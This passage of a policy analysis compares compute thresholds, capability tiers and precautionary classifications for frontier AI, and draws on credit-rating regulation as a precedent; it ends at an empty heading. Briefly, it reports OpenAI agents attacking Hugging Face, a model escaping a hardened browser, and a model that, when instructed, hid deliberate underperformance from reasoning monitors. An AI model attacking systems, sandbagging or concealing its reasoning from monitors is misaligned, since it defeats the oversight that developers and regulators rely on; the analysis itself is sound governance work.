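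Ord starts from earlier research on the trade-off between the two kinds of compute. Increasing run-time compute tenfold often improves performance as much as increasing initial training compute by a factor of between three and ten. In orders of magnitude (factors of ten), that is between 0.5 and 1 for each order of magnitude of run-time compute, and Ord uses 0.7 as a rule of thumb:

effective orders of magnitude = orders of magnitude of training + 0.7 × orders of magnitude of run-time compute

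The table applies this to a model trained with 10^24 FLOP. It shows how much training compute another model would need to perform equally well without the extra run-time compute.

| Run-time compute multiplied by | At 0.5 | At 0.7 | At 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 3.2 × 10^24 | 5.0 × 10^24 | 10^25 |
| 100 | 10^25 | 2.5 × 10^25 | 10^26 |
| 1,000 | 3.2 × 10^25 | 1.3 × 10^26 | 10^27 |
| 10,000 | 10^26 | 6.3 × 10^26 | 10^28 |

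Ord uses the middle figure in the last row as his example and rounds it up to 10^27. Even at the lowest rate, a hundredfold increase would bring the model level with one at the EU threshold.

Ord gives several reasons to treat the formula as only a rough guide. Many methods reach a plateau, so a GPT-4-level model with 100,000 times the usual run-time compute might waste most of it. Developers are quickly pushing these plateaus back, though. OpenAI demonstrated its o3 model using 10,000 times as much compute as its smallest reasoning model, without reaching a plateau. Extra run-time compute also helps some tasks much more than others, mainly those whose answers the model can check, such as programming, and those that take people a long time. Hacking fits this description fairly well because an attacker can see whether an attempt has worked, but designing a pathogen fits it less well because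 checking the result takes laboratory work.

The cost of run-time compute also limits the danger. Someone has to pay for it on every task, and if each task takes a hundred times as much compute, the same chips can handle only 1% as many tasks. A dangerous capability that depends on run-time compute would therefore spread more slowly than one that came from training. This is less reassuring for catastrophic risks, because an attacker may need to succeed at only a few tasks and could spend heavily on those.

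Ord wrote when reports suggested that initial training was reaching its limits. Bengio and colleagues found that larger runs still improve performance, which weakens that part of Ord's argument. If the best models still need very large runs, a threshold will capture most of them. But other developers could use run-time compute to bring smaller models to the frontier level of a year or two earlier without crossing the threshold.

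### Hooker's critique and the case for an imperfect filter

In *On the Limitations of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* (2024), Sara Hooker, who then led Cohere's research lab, rejects compute thresholds in their current form. She argues that the relationship between compute and risk is too uncertain and changes too quickly to support a fixed number. Better data and training methods can replace compute, and researchers have a poor record of predicting which abilities appear at which scale. No legislature has explained why it chose 10^25 or 10^26 rather than another figure.

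Hooker's main evidence comes from a public leaderboard of language models, on which a growing number of large models scored below the best model with fewer than 13 billion parameters. For example, Llama 3 8B easily outperformed Falcon 180B. But these comparisons use the number of parameters, which isn't the same as compute. A model with 8 billion parameters trained on 15 trillion tokens uses as much compute as one with 180 billion parameters trained on about 670 billion tokens. The models Hooker names also all appear to have been trained with less than 10^25 FLOP, so no law would have treated them differently. The comparisons show that size is a poor guide to capability among small and medium-sized models. R1 is stronger evidence against the thresholds, but it came out after the essay.

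Hooker also objected that no deployed model had reached 10^26 operations, so the American threshold addressed only hypothetical future risks, and that no policy specified how to count operations. Both objections are now out of date, because models have passed 10^26 and the Commission has published counting rules. Hooker's objection that thresholds ignore present harms still holds. Larger models tend to produce more toxic text and leak more memorized personal data, but these harms appear at far less compute than either threshold.

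Hooker would replace the fixed number with a percentile of the models released each year, and would combine compute with several measures of performance in a risk index. But a percentile threshold would cover more models if other developers released more small ones, even if nothing changed at the frontier. A threshold that captured the top 1% of 1,000 models would cover ten, and the release of another 1,000 small models would raise that to twenty.

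Heim and Koessler cite Hooker's essay to support their view that compute is a crude proxy, but they still consider compute good enough for an initial filter. They also expect any weakening of the link between compute and risk to be gradual, which would give regulators time to adjust.

Transformer's *Abandon compute thresholds at your peril* argues that without a threshold, a regulator that wanted to measure danger directly would have to require expensive tests of every new model. That would mean thousands of evaluations of harmless models, which only the largest companies could afford. The article appeared soon after Governor Newsom vetoed SB 1047, an earlier California bill on frontier models, in September 2024. As an example, it suggested a threshold above GPT-4's compute and below what people then expected GPT-5 to use. But GPT-5 used less compute than expected, so a regulator who followed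 the old trend and set the threshold just under 10^27 would have missed it.

The defense works much better for harmless models that the threshold captures than for dangerous models that it misses. Capability tests can release a harmless model, so the error costs only the price of the tests. A model below the threshold never reaches the tests, so the second stage can't correct the mistake. Missing dangerous models is therefore acceptable only if the regulator has another way to find them. Transformer partly accepts this, and points to versions of SB 1047 that also covered models with capabilities similar to those of models at the threshold, though it calls that clause "a bit of a fudge".

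### Designation under the EU AI Act

Article 51(1)(b) of the *EU AI Act* provides such a second route by letting the European Commission designate models below the threshold. According to the Commission, the criteria in Annex XIII include evaluations of the model's capabilities, its number of users, its scalability and its access to tools. The annex also presumes that a model has a high impact on the EU market if at least 10,000 registered business users in the EU have access to it. R1 could therefore qualify despite its low compute.

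It is unclear whether the Commission has ever designated a model. Secondary reports conflict, and no designation appears to have become public by early October 2026. The European Commission's *Article 52* page says the Commission must publish and update a list of models with systemic risk, but no list seems to have appeared either, which would not be surprising since the system is very new. The Brussels Times' *EU's landmark AI Act imposes sweeping controls on tech giants* reported shortly before enforcement began in August 2026 that the scientific panel, whose alerts can lead to a designation, had held its first meeting. The Commission also opened a whistleblower tool and a channel through which companies that build on someone else's model can report suspected violations. Both could help it learn about models below the threshold.

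Even if the Commission uses designation actively, it will usually come late, because most of the criteria describe a finished model or one that people already use. DeepSeek let anyone download R1's parameters from the day of its release, so no later designation could have recalled the copies.

The European Commission also depends on information that the developer may not volunteer. Read literally, Article 51(1)(a) puts any model that matches the capabilities of the most advanced models in the systemic-risk class, whatever its compute. But the Commission's *General FAQ* calls this provision the "compute threshold condition", and a developer below the threshold has little reason to classify its own model as dangerous. Bank rules are clearer, since a bank that finds more risk than a credit rating implies must raise the risk weight itself.

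California's SB 53 has no designation procedure. A model like R1 would remain outside its frontier duties however capable it turned out to be.

### Other possible triggers

A regulator could miss fewer models by adding run-time compute to the threshold. Ord objects that the law would then regulate dangerous uses of models rather than dangerous models. The same model could be below the threshold when it answers a simple question and above it when it works for a day on a hard one, and the developer couldn't know in advance which uses would exceed it. Ord suggests covering all models above 10^26 FLOP of initial training, plus those above a lower figure, such as 10^24, that developers have trained to benefit from large amounts of run-time compute. This would probably capture R1. But nearly every leading model now reasons at length, so the lower figure would in practice become the threshold, and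 the number of models captured needlessly would rise sharply.

Supervising the uses directly would avoid that problem, but it needs different tools. Ansari assesses twenty mechanisms for monitoring, verifying or restricting run-time computation and finds that the technology for fifteen is already in commercial use. However, none is adequate against a state that runs the model itself, and they mostly depend on a commercial provider, so they are less effective when people run a downloaded model on their own hardware. Monitoring individual requests also intrudes on users' privacy far more than counting the operations in a training run.

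A threshold based on reach is easier to operate, and the EU already uses one in the Digital Services Act. The Commission designated ChatGPT as a very large online search engine in 2026, according to Business Standard's *EU classifies ChatGPT as 'Very Large Online Search Engine' under DSA*. Search Engine Journal's *ChatGPT Is Now A "Very Large Online Search Engine" In The EU* reports that OpenAI had declared about 159.1 million monthly users of ChatGPT's search function in the EU, more than three times the threshold of 45 million.

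Counting users suits harms that grow as more people use a model, such as effects on elections or on minors' mental health. It works poorly for weapons or hacking, where a handful of users could be enough to cause harm, and it misses models that a company uses only internally. It is also slow, since OpenAI's count covered the six months to March 2026 but the additional duties don't apply until January 2027. Transformer similarly objects that nobody can measure user numbers until after a model's release.

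Thresholds based on the company, which Ball and Ramakrishnan proposed for the Carnegie Endowment, would fit the GPT-5 case best. OpenAI's research spending rose while its final training run shrank, so a threshold on research spending would have kept covering the company whichever model it released. The number of covered companies would also grow more slowly than the number of models. Transformer argues that spending tracks performance less closely than compute does, but its objection concerns spending on a single model, not a company's whole research budget. Unlike the revenue tests in the American state laws, a spending threshold would also cover a well-funded laboratory that sells nothing.

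Company thresholds would still miss some efficient developers. At Heim and Koessler's optimistic rental price, a training run of R1's size costs about $3 million. DeepSeek's total research spending must have been much higher, but a spending threshold high enough to exempt startups might also exempt the next company like it. EU or California regulators would also struggle to check the accounts of a private firm in China. Company thresholds would also wrongly cover large companies that used their budgets for harmless products.

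A company threshold is also little help in deciding which safeguards each model needs. A covered company may release both a small translation model and a powerful hacking agent, and the regulator would still have to tell them apart by what they can do.

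## Capability tiers that apply by default

Capability tiers are the usual way to decide which safeguards a model needs based on what it can do. A tier combines a definition of a dangerous capability, a test for it, a set of safeguards, and a rule for models whose test results are inconclusive. Developers have written the least about this last rule, although several of the most important classifications since 2025 have depended on it.

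### How a tier works

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) covers three areas: biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and the use of AI to improve AI. Each area has two levels. A "High" capability makes an existing route to severe harm much more dangerous, while a "Critical" capability creates an unprecedented one. In biology, a model reaches High if it gives people with basic technical training meaningful help in making a known biological or chemical threat. OpenAI must then secure the model and add safeguards against misuse before releasing it.

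OpenAI starts with automated evaluations, each with a preset score that suggests the model may have reached the capability level. The biology evaluations cover five stages, from the idea for a weapon to its release. OpenAI can add slower tests, such as laboratory studies or attacks on the model by human experts. An internal Safety Advisory Group weighs the evidence and makes a recommendation, and OpenAI's leadership decides.

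The tests are only proxies, since nobody can ask a novice to build a real weapon. They also tend to understate what a model can do, because attackers may later find better prompts or tools than the testers had, so OpenAI treats any single result as a lower bound. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, written to comply with the EU's Code of Practice and California's SB 53, adds that some tests can help rule out a level, but that a high score doesn't prove the model has reached it. Weak models are therefore easy to classify, but a strong one can do well on every proxy and still leave doubt about whether it could help with a real attack.

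### Each developer's own definitions

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) has two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons, CB-1 and CB-2. At first glance, they closely resemble OpenAI's two levels.

| Level | What the model can do | Compared with | What the company does |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic CB-1 | Significantly help people with basic technical training make or obtain, and use, a potentially catastrophic weapon | Not stated | Filter dangerous requests, vet users who need exemptions, test the filters, protect the parameters |
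| OpenAI High | Give people with basic technical training meaningful help in making a known threat | Tools available in 2021 | Security controls, and safeguards against misuse before release |
| Anthropic CB-2 | Let a well-funded team create and use a new weapon without recruiting one of perhaps a few hundred top specialists | Best AI models of 2023 | Extend the CB-1 protections to more uses, advise policymakers on early detection |
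| OpenAI Critical | Let an expert develop a highly dangerous new threat, or produce a new or legally controlled biological agent with no human involvement | Not stated | Halt development until it has specified adequate safeguards |

OpenAI's and Anthropic's upper thresholds differ more than their lower ones, which nearly match. If a model could operate laboratory equipment and produce a known, legally controlled pathogen by itself, but couldn't help anyone design a new one, OpenAI would classify it as Critical and halt its development. At Anthropic, the same model would meet only the lower threshold, whose protections the company already applies. Like the other two companies, Google DeepMind defines its own thresholds, which it calls critical capability levels.

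The EU's Code of Practice standardizes the format of capability tiers but leaves their content to developers, so these differences remain. Each developer that signs must define its own "systemic risk tiers" and describe the safeguards it would need at each. The tiers must be measurable, refer to capabilities, and include at least one that the model hasn't reached. The developer must also justify its choices and estimate when its models will reach the next tier.

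Two OpenAI documents show that a tier can depend very little on the amount of harm it is meant to prevent. The *Preparedness Framework* defines severe harm as death or grave injury to thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. The *Frontier Governance Framework* uses the much lower figures in California's law, more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage. Yet both define the two biological levels in the same words. If OpenAI had derived its tiers from the amount of harm, California's figures should have lowered them.

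### The rule for doubt

When the evidence is inconclusive, a developer can put the model in the lower tier until someone proves it dangerous, or in the higher tier until someone proves it isn't. The choice depends on what each mistake would cost. Let p be the probability that the model has the capability, H the harm that the safeguards would be expected to prevent if it does, and C the cost of the safeguards. The higher tier is worth applying when:

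p × H > C, or p > C / H

Suppose, for illustration, that safeguards cost $50 million and would prevent $5 billion of harm if a model has the dangerous capability. The higher tier should then begin at a 1% probability that the model has it. A model with a 3% chance belongs in that tier, even though it very probably lacks the capability. When the potential harm is this large, requiring safeguards only once the capability is more likely than not would be too late.

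Anthropic adopted a rule of this kind in October 2024. Its policy had previously relied on tests specified in advance. The new version required a positive case that a model was sufficiently far below each threshold, and applied the stricter safeguards if there wasn't one. OpenAI has reached the same result less formally. It says it has treated models as having crossed a threshold when it couldn't rule that out, even without direct evidence, but that statement doesn't commit it to doing so again.

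The Code of Practice requires a "safety margin" instead. Each developer must judge how large a margin it needs to allow for abilities that tests missed, later improvements and safeguards that attackers get around. The Code's introduction endorses the precautionary principle where scientific data is too poor for a full assessment, but it doesn't say that an unproven model goes in the higher tier.

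### Four precautionary classifications

Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025 under its AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3) safeguards, the first of its models to carry them. The company said it hadn't yet determined whether the model needed them, because it lacked evidence that Opus 4 was far enough below the threshold for helping people with basic training build weapons. ASL-3 requires defenses against misuse and theft that can withstand sophisticated attackers not backed by a state. These defenses include filters that screen requests and answers as the model runs. Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) says the company could apply the safeguards at once because it had begun preparing them when its newest model was Claude Sonnet 3.7, which didn't need them.

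The version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* then in force also called for a follow-up assessment to confirm that the model needed nothing stricter than ASL-3. Anthropic could therefore release the model even if it was unsure whether the model had crossed the first threshold, as long as it could rule out the next one.

OpenAI made a similar decision in July 2025 about ChatGPT agent, which can browse the web and operate a computer. The company had no definitive evidence that the agent could help a novice cause severe biological harm, but it applied the safeguards for High capability in biology. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) states that the company had outlined its preparations in June 2025, as its models approached that level, and that these included stronger safeguards, more testing and additional security controls.

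In February 2026, OpenAI treated GPT-5.3-Codex, a programming model, as High in cybersecurity. Again, it had no definitive evidence that the model had this capability but couldn't rule it out. In cybersecurity, the High tier requires OpenAI to protect against misuse and, if it uses the model internally on a large scale, against unauthorized actions by the model itself. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), the company's cyber safeguards combine training the model to refuse, automatically screening requests, and later detecting abuse that got through.

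The fourth case is the best documented. On August 7, 2026, after a few days of internal testing and expert assessments, OpenAI announced that it couldn't rule out Critical cyber capabilities in Astra, a model still in development. Preliminary results were strong, but OpenAI had not finished assessing Astra against the Critical definition. That definition requires a model to be able to break into many well-defended systems without human help, or to plan and carry out new kinds of attack on them. OpenAI tightened network and tool access, monitored every use of Astra that involved tools, and paused internal work that did not meet the new controls.

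OpenAI also paused one type of training for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) attributes the slowdown to both the doubt about Astra and a separate incident in which OpenAI's agents had attacked the AI platform Hugging Face, so the pause can't be credited to the rule for doubt alone. The company estimated that its new monitoring system uses about 20% as much computation as the activity it monitors.

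The doubt lasted 25 days, until OpenAI designated Astra Critical on September 1. Astra had scored 100% on a public test of exploiting known software flaws, but the answers might have been in its training data, so OpenAI built a new test from 20 more recently disclosed flaws. During that test, Astra found and used two flaws that nobody had reported. Under expert supervision, it also broke out of a well-defended browser and took full control of a well-defended operating system.

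Two days later, OpenAI released the model as GPT-6 Astra and initially limited its most advanced cyber functions to a small group of testers. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reported the company's warning that the safeguards might also block legitimate work. Astra refused 91.5% of the requests in OpenAI's own set of attempts to get around the restrictions, compared with 59% for its predecessor. Other safeguards had to handle the 8.5% that Astra did not refuse.

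Astra is the only one of the four models for which the developer later reported evidence that the precaution was right. It is hard to judge whether the precaution was right for the other three, because a model that causes no harm with safeguards might have caused none without them.

The case also showed that OpenAI was still working out what its top tier required. The *Preparedness Framework* says to halt development at Critical until OpenAI has specified adequate safeguards, and OpenAI had expected to update the document before any model reached that level. On August 18 it was still promising a revision, though it already had a model that might belong in that tier.

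Doubt about a model's capabilities is also likely to become more common. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports that Astra, when instructed to underperform on a test, could hide this from the monitors that read its reasoning. Nobody has shown that the model does this unprompted. But if a model can hide its abilities, a low score is weaker evidence that it lacks them. The *Preparedness Framework* suggests finding a test method that defeats the deception or, failing that, assuming a cautious upper bound on the model's capabilities.

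### What the companies' rules leave open

In all four cases, the developer itself decided that it was in doubt. "Cannot rule out" has no agreed meaning, and neither company states a probability. If two developers each saw a 4% chance that their models had crossed a threshold, one could announce a precautionary classification while the other announced that its model was below the threshold.

A decision about Claude Opus 4.6 shows how much discretion this leaves developers. Anthropic (2026) concluded in February that the model hadn't crossed the threshold for automating AI research, but acknowledged that confidently ruling this out was becoming harder and required more subjective assessments than it would like. It still published a report on the risk that the model might sabotage its users' or developer's work, much as the higher tier would have required. That was a sensible compromise, but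 the conclusion didn't require it, and a less careful developer could have reached the same conclusion and published nothing.

A developer can also rewrite its rule. Anthropic's original policy committed it to pause development if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place before reaching the next level, as the research organization GovAI recounts in GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*. The current policy promises to delay only in certain competitive situations, such as when Anthropic has a clear lead. It also no longer contains the general rule that a model needs the stricter safeguards until Anthropic has shown it to be well below a threshold. (Its threshold for sabotage by AI systems does apply as soon as such sabotage is plausible.)

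Anthropic's reason for the change is that if a careful developer pauses alone, less careful ones may set the pace. OpenAI similarly reserves the right to adjust its safeguards if a competitor releases an equally dangerous model without comparable safeguards. It would do so only if overall risk doesn't rise meaningfully, and it would announce the change publicly and stay more protective than the competitor. Under Basel's standardized approach, the regulator sets the risk weights for all banks, so one bank can't use a lower weight because another has been reckless. This removes most of the problem the companies describe.

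### A default tier set by a regulator

A regulator could keep the companies' basic design but make the decisions itself. In the sketch below, the regulator writes the definitions, assigns a starting tier and sets the duties. The capabilities are close to those in the companies' lower and upper levels, and the dividing lines are illustrative. The external score stands for a capability index produced by an independent body, whose reliability would need its own safeguards.

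| Tier | Capability | Starting condition (either one) | Duties |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base | Neither of the capabilities below | 10^25 FLOP or a score of 120 | Notify the regulator and take the prescribed tests |
| Guarded | Helps people with basic training make a known biological or chemical weapon, or automates attacks on reasonably well-defended computers | 10^26 FLOP or a score of 140 | Also filter dangerous requests, let outsiders test the filters, and protect the parameters from criminal groups |
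| Restricted | Helps experts make a new weapon, or attacks many well-defended systems without human help | 10^27 FLOP or a score of 160 | Also isolate the model during development, monitor all tool use, and limit dangerous functions to vetted users |

Compute determines a model's tier during training. The model's capability score can raise that tier afterwards, which would place an efficient model like DeepSeek's R1 in a higher tier than its compute alone would. Neither measure shows what kind of danger a model poses, so the starting tier applies to both biology and cybersecurity until there is evidence that the two need different tiers.

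The sketch needs three rules for movement between tiers:

- If the evidence is inconclusive, the model stays where it is. If the developer refuses a prescribed test, the model moves up one tier.
- If the regulator's evaluators put the probability of a higher tier's capability above a published level, here 5%, the model moves up immediately.
- The model moves down only when the regulator accepts the developer's evidence.

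The penalty for refusing a test avoids a flaw in Basel's rules for companies, which can leave a weak borrower better off without a rating.

Suppose a developer plans a training run of 3 × 10^26 FLOP. The model starts in the Guarded tier in both areas, so the developer must protect its parameters from the first day of training. The finished model gets an external score of 150, which does not change its tier in either area.

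The model then undergoes the prescribed tests. In biology, it answers technical questions well, but no one has yet studied whether novices can turn the answers into laboratory work, so the result is inconclusive and the model stays in the Guarded tier. In cybersecurity, it breaks into two of ten well-defended systems without help. The Restricted tier requires "many" systems, and the developer argues that two don't qualify. The evaluators put the probability that the model meets the definition at 15%, above the 5% threshold, so it moves up to Restricted. The developer may still release it, but only vetted users get the hacking functions.

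Two months later, the developer submits a study in which novices with access to the model did no better at laboratory tasks than novices with a search engine. If the regulator accepts the study, the model drops to Base in biology, and biologists no longer face filters that block some of their legitimate questions. The model stays in the Restricted tier in cybersecurity until the developer has better evidence. Under California's law, by contrast, the consequences of the same test results would depend on what the developer had written in its framework.

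In this sketch, the biology filters hindered legitimate research for two months without preventing any harm. The 5% line relies on the evaluators' judgment, and other evaluators might have put the probability at 4%. But the line is public and the same for every developer, so a dispute would be about the estimate, not about what "cannot rule out" means.

Anthropic's experience suggests a more serious objection. The company found fixed lists of controls for future capability levels "overly rigid" and now prefers to ask developers for a strong argument that their systems are safe. Ideally, it would have third parties decide which developers must make these arguments and whether the arguments are good enough. In banking terms, this is closer to supervised internal models than to a standardized approach. Anthropic's approach adapts better to new risks, but experts must review the argument for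 every AI model, and the European Commission has few such experts.

The objection is also weaker for capabilities that models already have. Anthropic still uses its safety levels to describe the protections on its current models, and OpenAI's safeguards at High are broadly similar. So a regulator could base the duties of the Guarded tier on existing practice. It would have much less practice to draw on for the Restricted tier, because OpenAI developed many of its safeguards for Astra within a few weeks and has used them on a released model only since September 2026.

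## Credit ratings as a precedent for outside capability scores

If a default tier rises with an outside score, somebody has to produce that score. Bank regulators have relied on credit ratings from outside agencies for decades, and those ratings failed badly before the 2008 financial crisis, even though the agencies could check them against a long record of defaults. No AI evaluator has a comparable record, so the reasons the ratings failed matter to anyone who wants to put a capability score into law.

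### How private ratings became law

American regulators began to use credit ratings in the 1930s. In 1936 they barred banks from buying bonds that "recognized rating manuals" classed as speculative. According to the Mercatus Center, a free-market research center, this gave private judgments "the force of law". The rule had a loophole, since anyone could set up an agency and give bonds high grades.

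The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) closed the loophole in June 1975, when it tied securities dealers' capital requirements to ratings. Only ratings from "nationally recognized" agencies counted, and the SEC named Moody's, Standard & Poor's (S&P) and Fitch. *Did Government Regulations Lower Credit Rating Quality?* (Behr, Kisgen and Taillard, 2014) reports that the SEC published no specific criteria for recognition. The SEC recognized only four more agencies over the next 25 years, and mergers eliminated all four.

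Basel II made recognition more systematic by having national supervisors judge each agency on six criteria: objectivity, independence, international access to its ratings, disclosure, resources and credibility. Objectivity required a rigorous method that the agency had tested against experience. Agencies also had to disclose the actual default rate for each grade. The Committee later added that an agency must not use ratings nobody asked for to pressure borrowers into paying, and must tell the supervisor about important changes in its methods. The criteria did not prohibit agencies from charging the borrowers they rated.

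The supervisor then had to decide which risk weight to assign to each agency's grades, because one agency's BBB might be another's BB. The Basel Committee's method bases this decision on the share of borrowers in each grade that default within three years.

| Grade | Long-run benchmark | Monitoring level | Trigger level |
|---|---|---|---|
| AAA to AA | 0.10% | 0.8% | 1.2% |
| A | 0.25% | 1.0% | 1.3% |
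| BBB | 1.00% | 2.4% | 3.0% |
| BB | 7.50% | 11.0% | 12.4% |
| B | 20.00% | 28.6% | 35.0% |

Of 1,000 companies with a BBB rating, about 10 should default within three years. If more than 24 do, the supervisor asks the agency why. If the figure stays above 30 for two years in a row, the supervisor presumes that the agency's standards have slipped and moves the grade to a higher risk weight, unless a temporary shock explains the defaults.

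The Committee also tried to stop banks from picking the most favorable rating. A bank must choose its agencies in advance and use them consistently for each type of loan. If two ratings give different weights, the higher weight applies. With three or more ratings, the bank takes the two lowest weights and uses the higher of them. For a company with ratings of A and BBB, the weight is 75%, but a third rating of AA would reduce it to 50%.

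These rules bind the bank that holds the debt, but the borrower can still choose which agencies rate it. If the borrower hires only the most generous agency, the bank has no second rating to compare with the first.

### What went wrong in structured finance

Investors originally paid for ratings by buying the agencies' manuals. Moody's began charging borrowers in 1970 and S&P in 1974, perhaps because photocopiers had made the manuals easy to share. Borrowers prefer a high rating to an accurate one, but an agency that rated thousands of companies could disappoint any one of them without risking much of its revenue.

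This protection was weaker for collateralized debt obligations (CDOs), which a few banks produced in large volumes. A CDO is a securitization that divides the claims on a pool of debts into layers called tranches. Losses hit the bottom tranche first, so the top one can earn an AAA rating even if the debts are mediocre. Banks had free access to the agencies' rating software and could redesign the tranches until the top one just qualified. If a bank disliked an agency's rating, it could pay a small fee to cancel the contract and go to another agency.

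A top rating was valuable to buyers whether or not it was accurate, because it reduced the capital they had to hold. Under Basel II's standardized approach, a €100 million tranche required €8 million of capital if rated BBB but only €1.6 million if rated AAA.

Shopping among agencies inflates ratings even if every agency is honest. Suppose three agencies make independent errors, each with a standard deviation of one grade. Each agency is right on average, but the highest of the three ratings averages about 0.85 grades too high. Agencies will disagree more about complex products, so an issuer can gain more by choosing among them.

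The agencies' own conduct made this worse. In *Did Subjectivity Play a Role in CDO Credit Ratings?*, Griffin and Tang (2012) compared the ratings of 916 CDOs with the output of the rating agency's model. They reported in their 2009 draft that the agency had departed from its model in the issuer's favor in 84% of cases. On average, the AAA tranche's share of the CDO was 12.1 percentage points larger than the model allowed.

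The agency raised the AAA share most for the worst CDOs. In the fifth of CDOs with the lowest results, the AAA share was 42.6% under the model, but the agency allowed 69.4%. In the fifth with the highest results, the AAA share was 85.3% and the adjustment was close to zero.

Griffin and Tang found that the good reasons an agency might have to depart from its model, such as insurance or an experienced manager, didn't explain the adjustments. CDOs with larger adjustments were also downgraded more often later, which wouldn't have happened if the agency had been using sound private information. Without the adjustments, and under the agency's published default standards, the AAA tranches would have been rated BBB on average. The data come from only one of the three big agencies.

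A comparison within one agency supports the view that incentives were to blame. Griffin and Tang (2011), in *Did Credit Rating Agencies Make Unbiased Assumptions on CDOs?*, found that the division that issued ratings made more favorable assumptions than the department that later monitored the CDOs. CDOs rated with the more favorable assumptions were more likely to be downgraded.

It is less clear how much damage shopping caused. Benmelech and Dlugosz, in *The Credit Rating Crisis*, found that tranches rated by only one agency were more likely to be downgraded by January 2008, which suggests that issuers had hidden less favorable opinions. But Griffin, Nickerson and Tang, in *Rating Shopping or Catering?*, found that AAA tranches rated by both Moody's and S&P did worse than those rated by only one of them. They attribute this to catering, in which an agency loosens its standards to match a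 more lenient rival. Requiring banks to use the less favorable of two ratings helps against shopping but not against catering, because catering leaves both ratings too high.

### Competition and official status

Many policymakers hoped that more competition would improve ratings. *How did increased competition affect credit ratings?* (Becker and Milbourn, 2011) tested this on ordinary corporate bonds, using the growth of Fitch. In the median industry, Fitch's share of ratings rose from less than a tenth in 1997 to about a third in 2007. Its share grew much faster in some industries than in others, so the study could compare industries while controlling for trends that affected them all.

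Where Fitch gained market share, S&P and Moody's gave higher ratings that tracked bond yields less closely. The ratings also became worse at predicting default. Companies that S&P rated speculative were 7.7 times as likely to default within three years as those it rated investment grade when there was little competition, but only 2.2 times as likely when competition was strong.

Becker and Milbourn found that accounting figures predicted default just as well in the industries where Fitch expanded, which is evidence against the possibility that Fitch grew where default was hard to predict. They got similar results when they replaced Fitch's actual share with a forecast based on its share in 1995. The finding is still disputed. Bae, Kang and Wang (2015), in *Does Increased Competition Affect Credit Ratings?*, found no relation between Fitch's share and the level of ratings after controlling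 for unobserved differences between industries.

Protection from competition doesn't seem to help either. *Did Government Regulations Lead to Inflated Credit Ratings?* (Behr, Kisgen and Taillard, 2018) compared Moody's ratings from before and after the SEC's 1975 decision. Companies with the same grade were more likely to default if they had received it after the decision. Among companies that Moody's first rated Baa, its equivalent of BBB, those rated after the decision were 19% more likely to fall to speculative grade.

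The 2014 draft compared ratings in force at the end of May 1975 with ratings issued between July 1975 and December 1978. Behr and colleagues counted defaults in both groups from July 1975 to the end of 1987, so both faced the same recessions. Moody's had already changed who paid for its ratings in 1970, so that change is unlikely to explain the difference between the groups. The effect disappeared when the study put the break in other years. The later group may still have contained younger companies, since all its ratings were new.

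Both studies fit the idea that a rating agency protects its reputation only while its future profits depend on that reputation. Competition can reduce those profits, and official recognition can guarantee them regardless of the quality of the ratings.

Opp, Opp and Harris (2013), in *Rating Agencies in the Face of Regulation*, model the effect of a legal advantage for high ratings. A simplified version with invented numbers shows how it works. An agency has 100 potential customers, of which 60 are sound. It can investigate them at a total cost of 200 and give only the sound ones a top grade. That grade is worth 10 to a customer for the information it gives investors, plus r for the capital it saves them:

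profit from careful rating = 60 × (10 + r) − 200

The agency could instead skip the investigation and give everyone a top grade. Investors would know that the grade contained no information, but would still pay for the capital saving:

profit from rating everyone highly = 100 × r

If r is 2, the agency earns 520 by rating carefully and 200 by rating indiscriminately. If r is 15, it earns 1,300 by rating carefully and 1,500 by rating indiscriminately. The agency stops investigating once r exceeds 10.

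In the full model, a small legal advantage can make ratings more or less informative, but a large one makes them uninformative. This can happen even if no investors are fooled, so informing them better wouldn't prevent it. A regulator who attaches very different duties to two AI tiers puts the same kind of pressure on whoever produces the score that separates them.

### The repairs

After the crisis, lawmakers mostly tried to reduce the role of ratings. Section 939A of the Dodd-Frank Act of July 2010 ordered US federal agencies to remove ratings from their rules and find other measures of creditworthiness. In October 2010 the Financial Stability Board, which coordinates financial regulation among large economies, published principles that asked authorities everywhere to reduce their reliance on ratings and asked banks to make their own credit assessments.

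Replacing ratings proved difficult. American bank regulators went back to a flat 100% risk weight for most company loans and based the weights for foreign governments largely on country risk grades from the OECD. The Basel Committee proposed weighting company loans by the borrower's revenue and its ratio of assets to equity, but restored ratings a year later. As a safeguard, its 2017 rules let a bank's own due diligence raise a weight but not lower it.

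These repairs did little to change who chooses and pays the agency. Congress asked the SEC to study a system in which an independent board would assign agencies to structured products, but the SEC never introduced such a system. Behr and colleagues cite research in which agencies paid by investors were more accurate than those paid by issuers. Egan-Jones, an investor-paid agency, maintained the quality of its ratings after the SEC recognized it. Egan-Jones is only one small agency, but its record suggests that official status does less harm when the rated company isn't the customer.

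The one-way rule is the easiest for an AI regulator to copy, and the earlier sketch of default tiers already applies it to outside scores.

### Candidate scores for AI models

A score fit for this purpose should come from a body that the developer can't influence, keep the same meaning over time, and predict harm. No existing score meets all three conditions.

#### Epoch AI's Capabilities Index

Epoch AI's index combines results from many benchmarks, which are standard sets of test problems. It estimates a capability C for each model, and a difficulty D and a steepness a for each benchmark, so that the predicted score is:

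score = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(C − D)))

A model whose capability equals a benchmark's difficulty should score 50%. If a is 0.1, a model whose capability is ten points higher should score about 73%. The method can compare models that took different tests, as long as results from enough other models link those tests. Epoch AI gives GPT-4 a score of 125.8, GPT-5 150 and GPT-6 Astra 167. These models would start in the Base, Guarded and Restricted tiers, respectively, under the earlier sketch of default tiers, which draws lines at 120, 140 and 160.

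Epoch AI's index is fairly stable. Its scores for OpenAI's o1 differ by 0.4 points between editions, which is about ten days of progress at the frontier's recent pace. But the index measures general ability, and two models with the same score could differ greatly in how much they help someone make a weapon.

Epoch AI doesn't sell ratings to developers, but OpenAI paid for its set of difficult mathematics problems, FrontierMath, and has access to most of the problems and solutions. Epoch AI later admitted it should have been more open about this.

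#### METR's time horizons

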